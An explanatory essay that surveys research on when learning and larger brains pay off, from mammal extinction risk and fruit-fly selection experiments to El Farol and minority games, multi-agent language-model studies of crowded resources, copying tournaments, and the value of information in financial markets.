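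In *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, Asanbe (2026) studied 314 species and found that a larger brain was the most consistent predictor of extinction risk across different kinds of threat, including farming, hunting, building and climate change. Asanbe attributes this partly to the fact that large-brained species develop slowly and breed late. Consistent with this, species with longer generations were at greater risk overall. But many of the large-brained species are primates and carnivores, which people hunt and trade for reasons that may be unrelated to how fast they breed.

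### The survival of young primates

Slow breeding is a serious disadvantage even for species that aren't hunted. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) estimates that in primates, a brain one standard deviation larger is associated with a first birth 0.6 standard deviations later, a birth rate 0.5 lower, and a maximum lifespan only 0.2 longer. On those figures, large brains seem to be a net disadvantage, and the largest-brained primates can barely increase their numbers even in ideal conditions.

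The missing benefit of a larger brain may be that more young survive. Song and van Schaik collected long-term records of 18 primate species in largely undisturbed habitats, where people neither fed nor hunted them. In larger-brained species, more females survived to breeding age, although they took longer to reach it. The advantage was already visible in the first year, when an infant can do little for itself, so the researchers credit the parents' care and protection. Alternatively, because young primates often die if they lose their mother, natural selection may favour mothers that live cautiously and breed slowly, with large brains playing little part.

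If the benefit is real, it would help explain why large brains can be an advantage in an undisturbed forest and a handicap in a hunted one. Suppose that in a small-brained species each female has one daughter a year, a quarter of the daughters survive to breed, and a quarter of the adults die each year. In a large-brained species, each female has one daughter every five years, half of the daughters survive to breed, and a tenth of the adults die each year. Both populations are stable. Now hunters begin to kill another tenth of the adults every year. The first species can make up the loss if the survival of its daughters rises from 25% to 35%, but the second can do so only if every daughter survives to breed.

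Large brains would then help as long as animals or their parents can avoid most deaths by behaving more cleverly. Guns and bulldozers cause many deaths that monkeys cannot avoid by being clever, and slow breeding makes those losses harder to replace. Abelson, who also found in 2016 that larger-brained living mammals are more likely to be endangered, offers a similar explanation for his own conflicting results. Birds fit this explanation reasonably well. Large brains do not seem to raise their risk of extinction, and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this is because many bird mothers have help feeding their young, so a larger brain need not mean fewer offspring.

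The mammal extinctions during and after the last ice age are harder to explain, because humans were hunting then too. Perhaps an alert animal could still learn to avoid human hunters. Dembitzer and colleagues argue that slow breeding cannot have been decisive, since the large-brained species survived, but their models did not include length of pregnancy or age at weaning. Large brains could have made species more vulnerable by slowing reproduction and still have improved their chances of survival overall. To test this, researchers would need to include brain size and breeding speed in the same model for both periods, but breeding speed is difficult to establish for extinct animals.

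Even perfect records would leave cause and effect uncertain. A large brain may lengthen life, but a long life also gives an animal more time to benefit from what it learns, which would favour a larger brain. van Schaik and colleagues expect influence in both directions, whereas most standard methods assume only one. Differences between species also don't directly show the marginal return on brain tissue, which depends on what slightly more of it would do for animals in the same population. Song and van Schaik note that measuring this properly would require breeding experiments in the wild, which they consider unrealistic for primates.

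## When learning beats fixed behaviour in fruit flies

Fruit flies can produce a new generation every two weeks, so a breeding experiment that would take centuries with primates takes about two years with them. A fruit fly has only about 100,000 neurons, but it can learn to avoid a smell that came with something unpleasant. It also has innate preferences, which need no experience. If an innate preference usually leads to the right choice, the benefits of learning may not outweigh its disadvantages. Biologists have used fruit flies to find out when natural selection favours learning and what disadvantages the ability brings.

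### Bitter orange and bitter pineapple

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, started with the descendants of 2,000 wild flies from Basel. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes how they set up eight experimental and eight control populations. In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes for laying eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For the first three hours, one dish in the experimental cages also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh dishes without quinine. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had never been bitter. A fly that still remembered which fruit to avoid would therefore leave more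 offspring.

The researchers switched the quinine between the pineapple and the orange each generation. Learning therefore helped the flies in every generation, while an innate preference for either fruit helped only in every other one. The control flies never encountered quinine, so they had no need to learn which fruit to avoid.

Unlike the guppy researchers, who chose the parents by brain size, Mery and Kawecki did not choose flies for their learning ability. That ability could evolve only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks in those cages. If better learners had laid far fewer eggs, they would have left fewer descendants, and the ability would not have spread.

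From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the control flies did. They had become faster learners, but their innate preferences had not changed, since without quinine they made the same choices as the controls. A single 45-minute exposure to a bitter fruit changed where they laid their eggs, while the control flies needed three or five exposures, depending on the fruit. After seven exposures, both groups avoided the bitter fruit equally. The experimental flies also remembered for longer, and still avoided the fruit three hours after training, whereas the controls no longer did after two.

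The improvement carried over to apple and tomato, which the flies had never encountered. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of the group's work, Kawecki reports that the flies also became better at associating a smell with violent shaking and remembered the association better a day later. Selection seems to have improved a fairly general ability to connect smells with unpleasant events.

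Mery estimated that by generation 23 better learning gave the experimental flies a 15% reproductive advantage in these conditions, other things being equal. Most of the improvement had happened by generation 20. In generation 27, insecticide accidentally killed one experimental and one control population and shrank several others, one of them to about 20 adults. Mery thinks the survivors had lost some of the genetic variation needed for further improvement, so the slowdown does not necessarily mean that the benefits of even better learning no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

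### What the better learners gave up

If flies can become much better learners in a few dozen generations, it is puzzling that wild flies have not already done so. Kawecki's explanation is that learning has costs, which can take two forms. A standing cost comes from having the ability, whether or not the animal uses it, and an operating cost comes from each use.

Mery and Kawecki found that better learners were at a disadvantage as larvae, which compete for food long before they could use their learning to choose where to lay eggs. The researchers could not tell these larvae from control larvae, so they tested each population against a third strain with white eyes. They put ten eggs from one population and ten from the white-eyed strain into each vial, with too little food for all of them. Control flies made up about 80% of the adults that emerged from their vials, compared with about 55%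 for the better learners. To check whether inbreeding had weakened the better learners, the researchers crossed flies from different populations, and the difference remained.

This disadvantage could easily outweigh the benefit. If the same total number of adults emerges from each vial, a share of 55% instead of 80% means 31% fewer survivors. Even with their 15% advantage in egg-laying, the better learners would leave only 1.15 × 0.69 = 0.79 times as many offspring as the controls. This rough estimate applies to larvae that are very short of food. The larvae in the selection experiment grew up on standard food, so their disadvantage was probably much smaller.

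The trade-off also appeared in reverse. When the group bred flies on very poor food, the larvae became better at growing on it, but the adults learned less well. This strengthens the evidence, because a harmful gene that had spread by chance among the better learners would not explain why hardier larvae grew into poorer learners.

*Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar two-way trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies from populations bred for better learning lived 15% less long on average than controls, close to the 18% difference between large-brained and small-brained guppies. Flies from other populations, bred for long life, learned almost 40% less well than their own controls when young, though the difference disappeared with age.

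Kawecki doubts that the shorter lifespan matters much in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to show signs of ageing. Competition between larvae matters more, because flies lay many eggs on small, short-lived patches of food. The better learners were not weaker in general, since with enough food they survived to adulthood as often as the controls and laid as many eggs when young.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether repeated learning reduces egg-laying. For 24 days, they used quinine to train flies to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next, with little food overnight. Other flies from the same populations followed the same routine without quinine. From about day 12, the trained flies from the better-learning populations laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with their untrained relatives. Training made no difference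 to egg-laying in the control populations, which learned almost nothing from it. Quinine or stress alone would probably have affected both kinds of population.

The five better-learning populations differed widely around this average, and only two showed a clear decline. In the last six days, the populations that still learned best had the largest losses in egg-laying (correlation −0.93). None of the five kept up both learning and egg-laying, though five is a small sample.

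Learning may have used energy that the flies would otherwise have put into eggs, though the researchers had no direct evidence of this. The results don't fit another possible explanation, that after so many changes the flies came to distrust both fruits and held back their eggs. If that were so, the most confused populations should have had both the worst learning scores and the fewest eggs, but the opposite happened.

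### When experience is the better guide

Whether learning is worth these costs depends on how well an animal would do without it. The behavioural ecologists David Stephens and Aimee Dunlap have developed a theory that compares the two, and a simple version needs only three numbers. Let f be the probability that a fixed, innate choice is right, and q the probability that a learned choice is right. Let c be the cost of learning, as a fraction of what a right choice is worth. If a wrong choice is worth nothing, learning does better when

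q − c > f.

Suppose a correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong choice earns 0, and learning uses up 0.1 points. A learner that is right 80% of the time then averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points. This is 0.1 more than a fixed choice that is right 60% of the time, but 0.2 less than one that is right 90% of the time. Even a learner that was always right would only match the 90% fixed choice, so a better brain would give no advantage over it unless it also reduced the points lost to learning.

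Learning can also lose when the fixed choice is poor. If unreliable experience makes a learned choice right only 65% of the time, the learner gets 0.55, less than the 0.6 from a fixed choice.

The fixed burden of maintaining an ability matters less to an animal that uses it often. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 unit of benefit, and maintaining the ability over a lifetime takes away 1 unit. That is 0.1 units per choice if the animal makes ten choices, but only 0.01 if it makes a hundred.

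Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* that environmental change can favour learning or work against it, although biologists have long described learning as an adaptation to change. If the environment changes from one generation to the next, innate choices become outdated and f falls. If it changes so fast that what an animal learned yesterday is wrong today, q falls as well. Predicting whether learning will evolve therefore requires knowing both how reliable experience is and how predictable the best action is without it.

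The quinine experiment strongly favoured learning on both counts. An innate preference for one fruit was right only in every other generation, so f was 0.5. The fruit that had been bitter was always the wrong one, so a fly that learned and remembered which fruit was bitter would almost always choose correctly.

Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory by varying the two conditions separately, in an experiment published as *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). They kept fruit flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how reliable experience was and how constant the best action was (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap's doctoral thesis). As the theory predicts, the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved. In some environments, selection worked against learning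 (summarised in Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015, *Experimental Evolution and Economics*). Mery and Kawecki's experiment could not have shown this, because it offered only conditions in which learning should help.

The same reasoning applies to what an animal learns about. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink if it is followed by illness, but not if it is followed by an electric shock. One explanation is that, for the rats' ancestors, taste predicted illness much better than it predicted other dangers.

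Dunlap and Stephens recreated this kind of history in an experiment published in 2014. An unpleasant taste went with a smell, a colour, both or neither, and the researchers varied how reliable each signal was. After 40 generations, flies learned more easily about smells than colours if smell had been the reliable signal for their population, and more easily about colours if colour had been. The review *Origins of Knowledge* treats this as evidence that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what it learns easily. An animal can thus put less effort into learning about signals that have rarely been useful.

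Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) write in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that there are still few direct tests of this kind, and that the definition of "change" varies between models. Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to identify which changes matter to an animal, let alone measure them.

The fixed choice can also improve over the generations. Kawecki's review describes an experiment in which the same fruit was right in every generation, so flies could evolve an innate preference for it. Only some populations could also learn from quinine which fruit to avoid. The chance to learn slowed the evolution of an innate preference when orange was the right fruit, but sped it up when pineapple was.

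Kawecki suggests that this happened because the flies already preferred orange. A fly with only a weak preference for orange could make up for it by learning and do almost as well as a fly with a strong one, so selection had less of a difference to act on. With pineapple, a fly that strongly disliked the fruit would rarely try it and might still dislike it if it did, while a fly with a milder dislike could learn to use it, so learning increased the difference between them. Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis and does not rule out other explanations.

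### Males without rivals

Competition for mates may also help to maintain the ability to learn. Brian Hollis and Kawecki bred some populations of fruit flies under monogamy, so males had no rivals, and let males in other populations compete for females. They then put males into a vial with one receptive female and five unreceptive ones and counted how many mated within an hour. Males from the populations with competition soon concentrated on the receptive female. Those from the monogamous populations wasted time courting females that rejected them, and Hollis told The New York Times (2014) that they were "just not figuring it out."

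Kawecki also reviews an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Male flies recognise unreceptive females largely through learning. After 21 generations, males from populations where the sexes mixed for two weeks per generation were better at this than males from populations where they mixed for only 18 hours.

Both results suggest that males lose some of this ability when they have less use for it. They are weaker evidence about competition itself, because a monogamous male has neither rivals nor a choice between females, and the loss of either could make learning less valuable. If rivalry is the main reason, a male that learns quickly benefits largely by taking matings from other males, since his learning doesn't increase the number of receptive females. How much he gains also depends on how well his rivals learn.

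### Wasps that learned fast and pheasants that changed slowly

The costs in Mery and Kawecki's flies may not be typical of other animals. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let wasps feed on pupae for an hour on blue or yellow paper, tested a day later whether the wasps preferred that colour, and bred from those that learned well. The average score rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations, where 0 means no learning and 100 means a perfect preference.

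The better learners were as large as the control wasps, had as much fat and produced as many offspring. They remembered at least as well over five days, and earlier work had found no difference in brain size. The result for lifespan was less clear. At any given age, the better learners were 22% more likely to die, but the true figure could plausibly range from 12% less likely to 69% more likely. The wasps also had plenty of honey and water. Among the flies, better learners were at the greatest disadvantage when larvae competed for too little food, and the researchers did not test the wasps under those conditions.

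If being good at learning reduces fitness even when the ability isn't used, the ability should gradually decline once researchers stop selecting for it. After 22 generations without selection, the wasps still scored about 17 points more than the controls. Wasps that the team kept selecting every six or seven generations scored 25 points more. Liefting and colleagues interpret the gap between the two groups as a slow decline, which would mean that the ability reduces fitness only slightly. But the occasional selection may also have improved the second group further, in which case the gap would be weak evidence about the effect on fitness.

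Liefting and colleagues suspect that the more important drawbacks of learning come from how animals use what they learn. Learning takes time, and an animal that learns very quickly may act on misleading information. Laboratory tests of lifespan and egg-laying would not detect these drawbacks.

A study of pheasants suggests that flexible behaviour can be a disadvantage in the wild. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues reared pheasant chicks in Devon and taught them to find hidden mealworms. In one year the chicks could use the location of a small well to work out whether it contained a mealworm, and in the next year they could use its colour. Once the chicks had practised, the researchers reversed the rule. At ten weeks old, the birds moved to a large, roofless pen with food, from which they could fly out into countryside where there were foxes.

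Of the 154 birds analysed, those that adjusted slowly to the reversed rule were more likely to be alive at four months old. Birds that learned the original rule quickly survived better if they were heavy but worse if they were light.

The slow reversers had also been less exploratory as chicks, so they may have stayed closer to the pen, where food was plentiful and foxes could not get in. In the model's terms, a bird that kept its old habits there would have been right most of the time, and trying something new could be fatal. Temperament could therefore explain the result as well as cognition can.

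The way the researchers measured learning adds to the uncertainty. They compared each bird's first fifteen choices under a rule with its last fifteen, and counted a large improvement as fast learning. A bird that understood the reversed rule after three or four choices would have done well in the first fifteen and had little room to improve, so the researchers could have classed it as slow.

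## Crowded resources where rivals learn or copy

In the quinine experiments, the fruit that had never been bitter was the right choice no matter how many flies laid their eggs on it. But many resources, such as a patch of food, a quiet road or a charging point, become less useful as more competitors choose them. This crowding makes it harder to benefit from learning, because a competitor has to predict the choices of rivals who are also learning.

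### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the best-known example in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes a group of people who decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable only if attendance stays below a threshold, and they can base their decisions only on past attendance.

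Suppose 100 people are each deciding whether to go to a bar that is pleasant with up to 60. If they all use the same forecasting method, everyone goes when it predicts a quiet night and nobody goes when it predicts a crowd. Either way the forecast is wrong because everyone acted on it. According to *AI-Farol* (2026), the problem has no purely deductive solution, so people have to learn from experience.

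They could do fairly well without forecasting at all. If each person independently goes with a probability of 60%, attendance averages 60 and typically misses that by about 5. The trouble starts when people make similar decisions. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the variance of attendance when N people each go with probability p:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

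Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's decisions, and the square root of the variance is the typical miss. For 100 people, the typical miss is 4.9 with no correlation and 16 with a correlation of 0.1. People who think slightly alike can therefore do much worse than people who decide by tossing weighted coins.

### What a longer memory is worth

In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced Arthur's problem to a simpler one, now known as the minority game, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If they all tossed coins, about 46 would win on average. Any shortfall from 50 is waste, since more players could have joined the winning side without making it the majority.

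Players know only which side won in recent rounds. A player with a memory of three sees the last three winners, which can form eight sequences. A strategy is a table with a choice for each sequence. Each player gets a few of these tables at random, keeps track of how well each would have done so far, and uses the one with the best record. With a memory of ten, a table needs a choice for each of 1,024 sequences.

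Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, measured the waste for 101 players with two strategies each. Players with very short memories did much worse than if they had tossed coins. Waste was lowest at a memory of six, where players did better than coin-tossers. With longer memories, waste slowly rose towards the coin-tossing level.

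The players with short memories fail because they all learn the same thing from each result. Suppose the sequence A, A, B comes up for the first time and A wins the next round. Every strategy that picked A gains a point. When the sequence comes up again, players prefer those strategies, so only players whose two strategies both pick B choose B. About a quarter of the players, or 25 of the 101, are in that position and win, while the rest crowd onto A and lose.

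When memories are very long, players' strategies have so little in common that their choices resemble independent coin tosses. An intermediate length works best, and it depends on the number of players. Savit and colleagues found the least waste when the number of possible sequences was about half the number of players, which for 1,001 players means a memory of about nine rounds.

Challet and Zhang tested whether a longer memory helps the player who has it by mixing players with memories from one to ten in a population of 1,001. Those with longer memories won more often on average, but the gain levelled off at about six. Challet and Zhang think this is because the players learn only which side won, so there is nothing more to find in the record. Success fell as the number of strategies per player rose from two to nine, because players kept switching to strategies that then performed badly.

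Challet and Zhang also let the population evolve by regularly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best, sometimes giving the copy a slightly longer or shorter memory. The average memory started at two, grew in what they call an arms race, and then levelled off. Longer memory carried no penalty in this simulation, except that players took longer to learn with it. If each extra unit had carried a penalty, memory would presumably have stopped growing sooner.

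Up to a point, more cognition benefits the players in this game as a group, because less waste means more winners. But in the simple Tullock contest, rivals spend more and more on a prize that stays the same.

### Why a stubborn player can beat learners

In a small group, a player who always chooses the same side can benefit because the others adjust, although Challet and Zhang argued that such adjustment would prevent any lasting advantage. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, give an example with five players who repeatedly choose one of two actions, here called left and right. In each round, a player earns the number of others who chose the opposite action. If everyone chooses at random, each earns 2 on average.

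Now let one player always choose right while the other four learn from their earnings. The learners shift between left and right until both pay them equally well. Let p be the share of rounds in which a learner chooses right. A learner who goes left earns 1 from the stubborn player and an average of 3p from the other three learners. A learner who goes right earns 3(1 − p). The two are equal when

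1 + 3p = 3(1 − p), so p = 1/3.

Each learner still earns 2. The stubborn player meets four learners who each go left two-thirds of the time, so it earns 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

Neither action would earn the learners more, so they have not made a mistake. But a choice earns something now and also changes what the others learn to do later. The learners respond only to what they earn now, while the stubborn player benefits from teaching them to go left. If the other four chose at random forever, a stubborn player would earn 2 like everyone else.

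Learning carries no penalty in this example, yet the fixed choice does better. The rule q − c > f, which compared learning with a fixed choice in fruit flies, took the quality of each choice as given. Here that quality depends on how the other players behave, including how many are stubborn. The table extends the calculation to groups with more players who always choose right.

| Players who always choose right | Each of them earns | Each learner earns |
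|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

The first and second players to commit both gain. A third player would earn 2 either way, and a fourth would drop from 3 to 1. So commitment is also subject to crowding, and it is risky for a player who can't tell who else will commit. Its advantage also shrinks in large groups. By the same calculation, a single stubborn player earns a third more than the learners in a group of five, but only 1% more in a group of 101.

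McNamara and colleagues simulated evolution in groups of ten animals that could either search for food or take some of what others found. In one version, three inherited types emerged: one biased towards searching, one biased towards taking, and one that had little bias and learned quickly. In another version, with a different learning rule, flexible learners lived alongside animals that started out taking food from others. Learning survived in both versions, but flexibility was not best for every animal. In a third simulation, about fighting, the pressure towards such differences was very weak. The researchers did not test these results on live animals.

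### Small language models and a shared resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, put seven AI agents in a similar situation. In each round, every agent either tries to use a resource or holds back. The resource can serve C agents and is overloaded if more try. An agent scores a point for using it when there is room or for holding back when it is overloaded, and loses a point otherwise. Johnson varied C from one to six and ran each main set-up 20 times, with 500 rounds per run.

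Each agent contained a small language model that predicted the next number of users from the recent ones. A separate program used this prediction to calculate the chance that there would be room. An adjustable number determined how far the agent followed the prediction or did the opposite. Johnson compared five populations of increasing sophistication. The more sophisticated ones had different models, adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses, and in one case formed groups with similar agents.

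When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents (C/N below 0.5), the simplest population overloaded it least. When it could serve more than half, the two most sophisticated populations did best, with almost no overload at high capacity. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. The grouped agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one loner. A bloc of three that moves together overloads a resource with room for one or two, but fits into one with room for four.

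The agents in the simplest population tossed coins instead of forecasting. The coins were weighted to use the resource with probability C/N, so these agents' behaviour already took the capacity into account, while the other agents never saw it. With room for one agent, such coins overload the resource in 26% of rounds, whereas the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 92%. A well-chosen random rule can therefore beat adaptation, but choosing it requires knowing the capacity. When there was room for five or six, only three or four of the grouped agents typically tried to use the resource, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

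Some agents scored well while the system failed, mostly by earning points for staying away from the overloaded resource. When the resource had room for only one agent, grouped agents that tended to follow their model's prediction won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 92%. Nobody can use an overloaded resource, so an agent can have used it successfully in at most about 8% of rounds. In a real shortage of charging points, most of these winning agents would have been left without a charge.

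The models had between 124 and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Johnson argues that cheap devices without reliable internet would run models of about this size. The agents also had only two options, and the program, rather than the models, formed the groups.

Johnson argues that the overloading is not caused by using small models, citing the study by Mori and Johnson, which used commercial models. With four agents and room for two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by independent coin tosses would do so in 31.25%.

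This is weak evidence that larger models do worse. Mori and Johnson gave the agents personalities and acknowledge that these and other settings may have differed between the large and small models. In runs with three large-model agents and room for one, changing only the agents' personality from cautious to optimistic raised the overload rate from 25% to 89%. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It places 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But each overload involves at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds had an overload, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Perhaps the 21% and 72.5% figures come from different runs.

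*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of identical models in single-round games without communication. Two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in games that reward players for choosing differently, while several smaller models came close to the worst possible result. Most of the smaller models also did badly in crowding games with four or more agents, but the researchers did not test the two newer models in those games because of the cost. It is therefore still unclear whether stronger models would overload a crowded resource less.

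More information about rivals may not help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small model play several games, including a version of the crowding game El Farol, and varied how many of the others' past moves each copy could see. In El Farol, the group tended to earn less as its members saw more, though not with every increase. In games where the agents gained by agreeing or by sharing discoveries, more information helped or made no difference. They tested only one model and one crowding game.

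### When copying pays

A competitor can copy what a rival has already worked out. Traders can infer from prices what others know, and AI developers can train a model on a rival's outputs. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that at least half the lines of code were new in only 3.8% of contest entries, and that half of the entries were nearly identical to the one in the lead.

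In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making it better off, a result now known as Rogers' paradox. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1. Learners always find it, but learning takes away 0.2, leaving them with 0.8. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong.

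When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they imitate is a learner, so they are right 90% of the time. They earn 0.9, more than the learners, and become more common. But then they increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be several changes out of date. If s is the share of copiers, a copier is right with probability

0.9 × (1 − s) / (1 − 0.9 × s).

If 90% of the population copied, a copier would be right only 47% of the time. Copiers and learners do equally well when 56% of the population copies, and everyone then earns 0.8, the same as if nobody copied. Copiers avoid the payoff lost to learning, but their extra errors cancel that benefit. If the environment changed in more than two generations out of ten, even the first copier would do worse than the learners.

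This is a paradox because copying seems to have made humans far more successful. Rogers' model leaves out much of what makes copying useful, such as choosing whom to copy and when. Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023), in *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, also object that models of this kind often let individuals give up some fitness to learn the best behaviour with certainty. That makes both individual learning and copying from a learner look more reliable than they are.

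### The copying tournament

To find out how best to copy, Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy in a simulated world and received 104 entries. The world had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour at random, observe another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only the last option earned anything, so agents gave up a round's earnings whether they learned by observing or by trying something new. Observers sometimes misjudged the payoff or picked up the wrong behaviour.

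Payoffs changed from time to time, so knowledge could become out of date. Agents died at random, after 50 rounds on average. Those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under many different conditions.

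The winner was discountmachine, by Dan Cownden and Tim Lillicrap. It learned almost entirely by observing, gave less weight to older information, and estimated how useful new information would be before using a round to get it. Successful strategies generally spent little time learning and did most of it just after payoffs had dropped, when their old knowledge was probably out of date.

Copying won because it gave better information, even though it took no less time. Agents used the best behaviour they knew, so an observer saw only what others had already selected. With the kind of payoffs used in the tournament, if a random behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the best of five has an average payoff of 2.28. Observing an agent that has tried five is therefore worth more than twice as much as trying one at random.

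Someone still has to discover new behaviours. In the tournament, copying errors supplied some of them, since an agent that copied wrongly picked up a random behaviour. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) report in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that when the organisers removed these errors, strategies that relied more on copying tended to produce populations with lower average earnings. Copying can thus benefit an individual greatly while leaving the group worse off. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the same problem in economic theory, where people who can learn from others' experiments may do too few of their own. Experiments with people have given mixed results.

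Copying also stops being useful when the environment changes too fast, but the threshold depends on how long trial and error takes. In the simulations by Turner and colleagues, agents could copy from the previous generation and then learn by trial and error. Copying became less common when the environment changed more often. It became more common when there were more behaviours to choose from, even if changes were frequent, because trial and error takes longer with more options. People may copy too little in any case. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that participants in several laboratory studies copied less than would have benefited them.

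The tournament left out crowding, because a behaviour had the same payoff however many agents used it. When a resource is crowded, copying a successful rival's choice can be enough to remove its advantage. Challet and Zhang tried copying in the minority game by repeatedly replacing the worst player with an exact copy of the best. Eventually all the players were copies of one player, and the waste was very large.

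## Speed and information in financial trading

In the copying tournament, an agent had to give up a round's earnings to observe someone else. Traders in a financial market give up less to learn from each other, because their trades move the price. If someone studies a company, concludes that its shares are worth more than they cost and buys a lot of them, the price rises, and other traders can guess that somebody has found good news. The higher price also leaves less profit for anyone else who does the same research.

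### Why prices cannot reveal everything

By the 1970s, many economists believed that prices in financial markets fully reflect all available information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that this cannot be true if information is costly. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some traders pay to find out what a share is worth. They buy when it is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive, at the expense of traders who have not paid.
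2. Their trades move the price towards the share's true value, so the other traders can learn part of the information for free.
3. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and the informed traders have to share the remaining profit among more people. The gain from being informed therefore falls.
4. Traders keep joining the informed group until the gain just covers the cost.
5. If the price revealed everything, each informed trader could stop paying and do equally well. But if they all stopped, the price would contain no information, and it would pay someone to start again.

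The market can therefore reach equilibrium only if something keeps the price from revealing everything informed traders know. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in the supply of shares add noise to the price. When the price falls, other traders cannot tell whether someone is selling because of bad news or because they need money to buy a house.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose research costs 100 a day and n informed traders together gain 2,000/(n + 1) a day from everyone else.

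| Informed traders | Combined gain | Gain for each | Left after paying 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 667 | 333 | 233 |
| 3 | 500 | 167 | 67 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 333 | 67 | −33 |

The first trader to do research earns ten times what it costs, but once four do it, none makes a profit. If better software cut the cost to 20 per trader, nine traders would do research and gain 22 each before costs. The combined gain of the traders doing research would fall from 400 to 200, because prices would be more accurate and leave less to exploit.

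Grossman and Stiglitz proved their result for a market in which a share's return has one part that traders can learn for a fee c and another that nobody can predict. Let a measure how much traders dislike risk, and let v be the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unpredictable part. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in the learnable part that the price leaves hidden is

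(e^(2ac) − 1) / v.

If v is 1 and a × c is 0.1, the price fails to reveal 22% of the information that traders can buy. Halving the fee reduces this to 11%. The amount of noise doesn't change this share, because more noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and the two effects cancel exactly. Better information always makes the price more revealing, but once the information is very precise, the price can reveal so much of it that fewer traders find it worth buying.

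### Knowing first and finding out

Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society benefits from this research. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, had already distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will soon see anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material.

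In his example, each person has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 if the weather is good, which has a 60% probability, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade promises of next year's corn. A unit deliverable only in good weather costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a unit deliverable only in bad weather costs 0.5.

A person who secretly learns that the weather will be good can sell a claim to 80 units of corn in bad weather, which only they know is worthless, for 40 units of present corn, and use those to buy a claim to another 133 units in good weather. The chance to receive the forecast privately raises a person's expected utility, calculated before they know what it will say, from 9.54 to 10.21. With the preferences Hirshleifer assumed, this is worth as much as having 40% more corn in both years.

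If everyone gets the forecast, prices adjust at once and nobody can gain by trading. Everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway, so expected utility stays at 9.54. The private return on the forecast is large, but the joint return is zero, or negative if anyone spent resources to get it.

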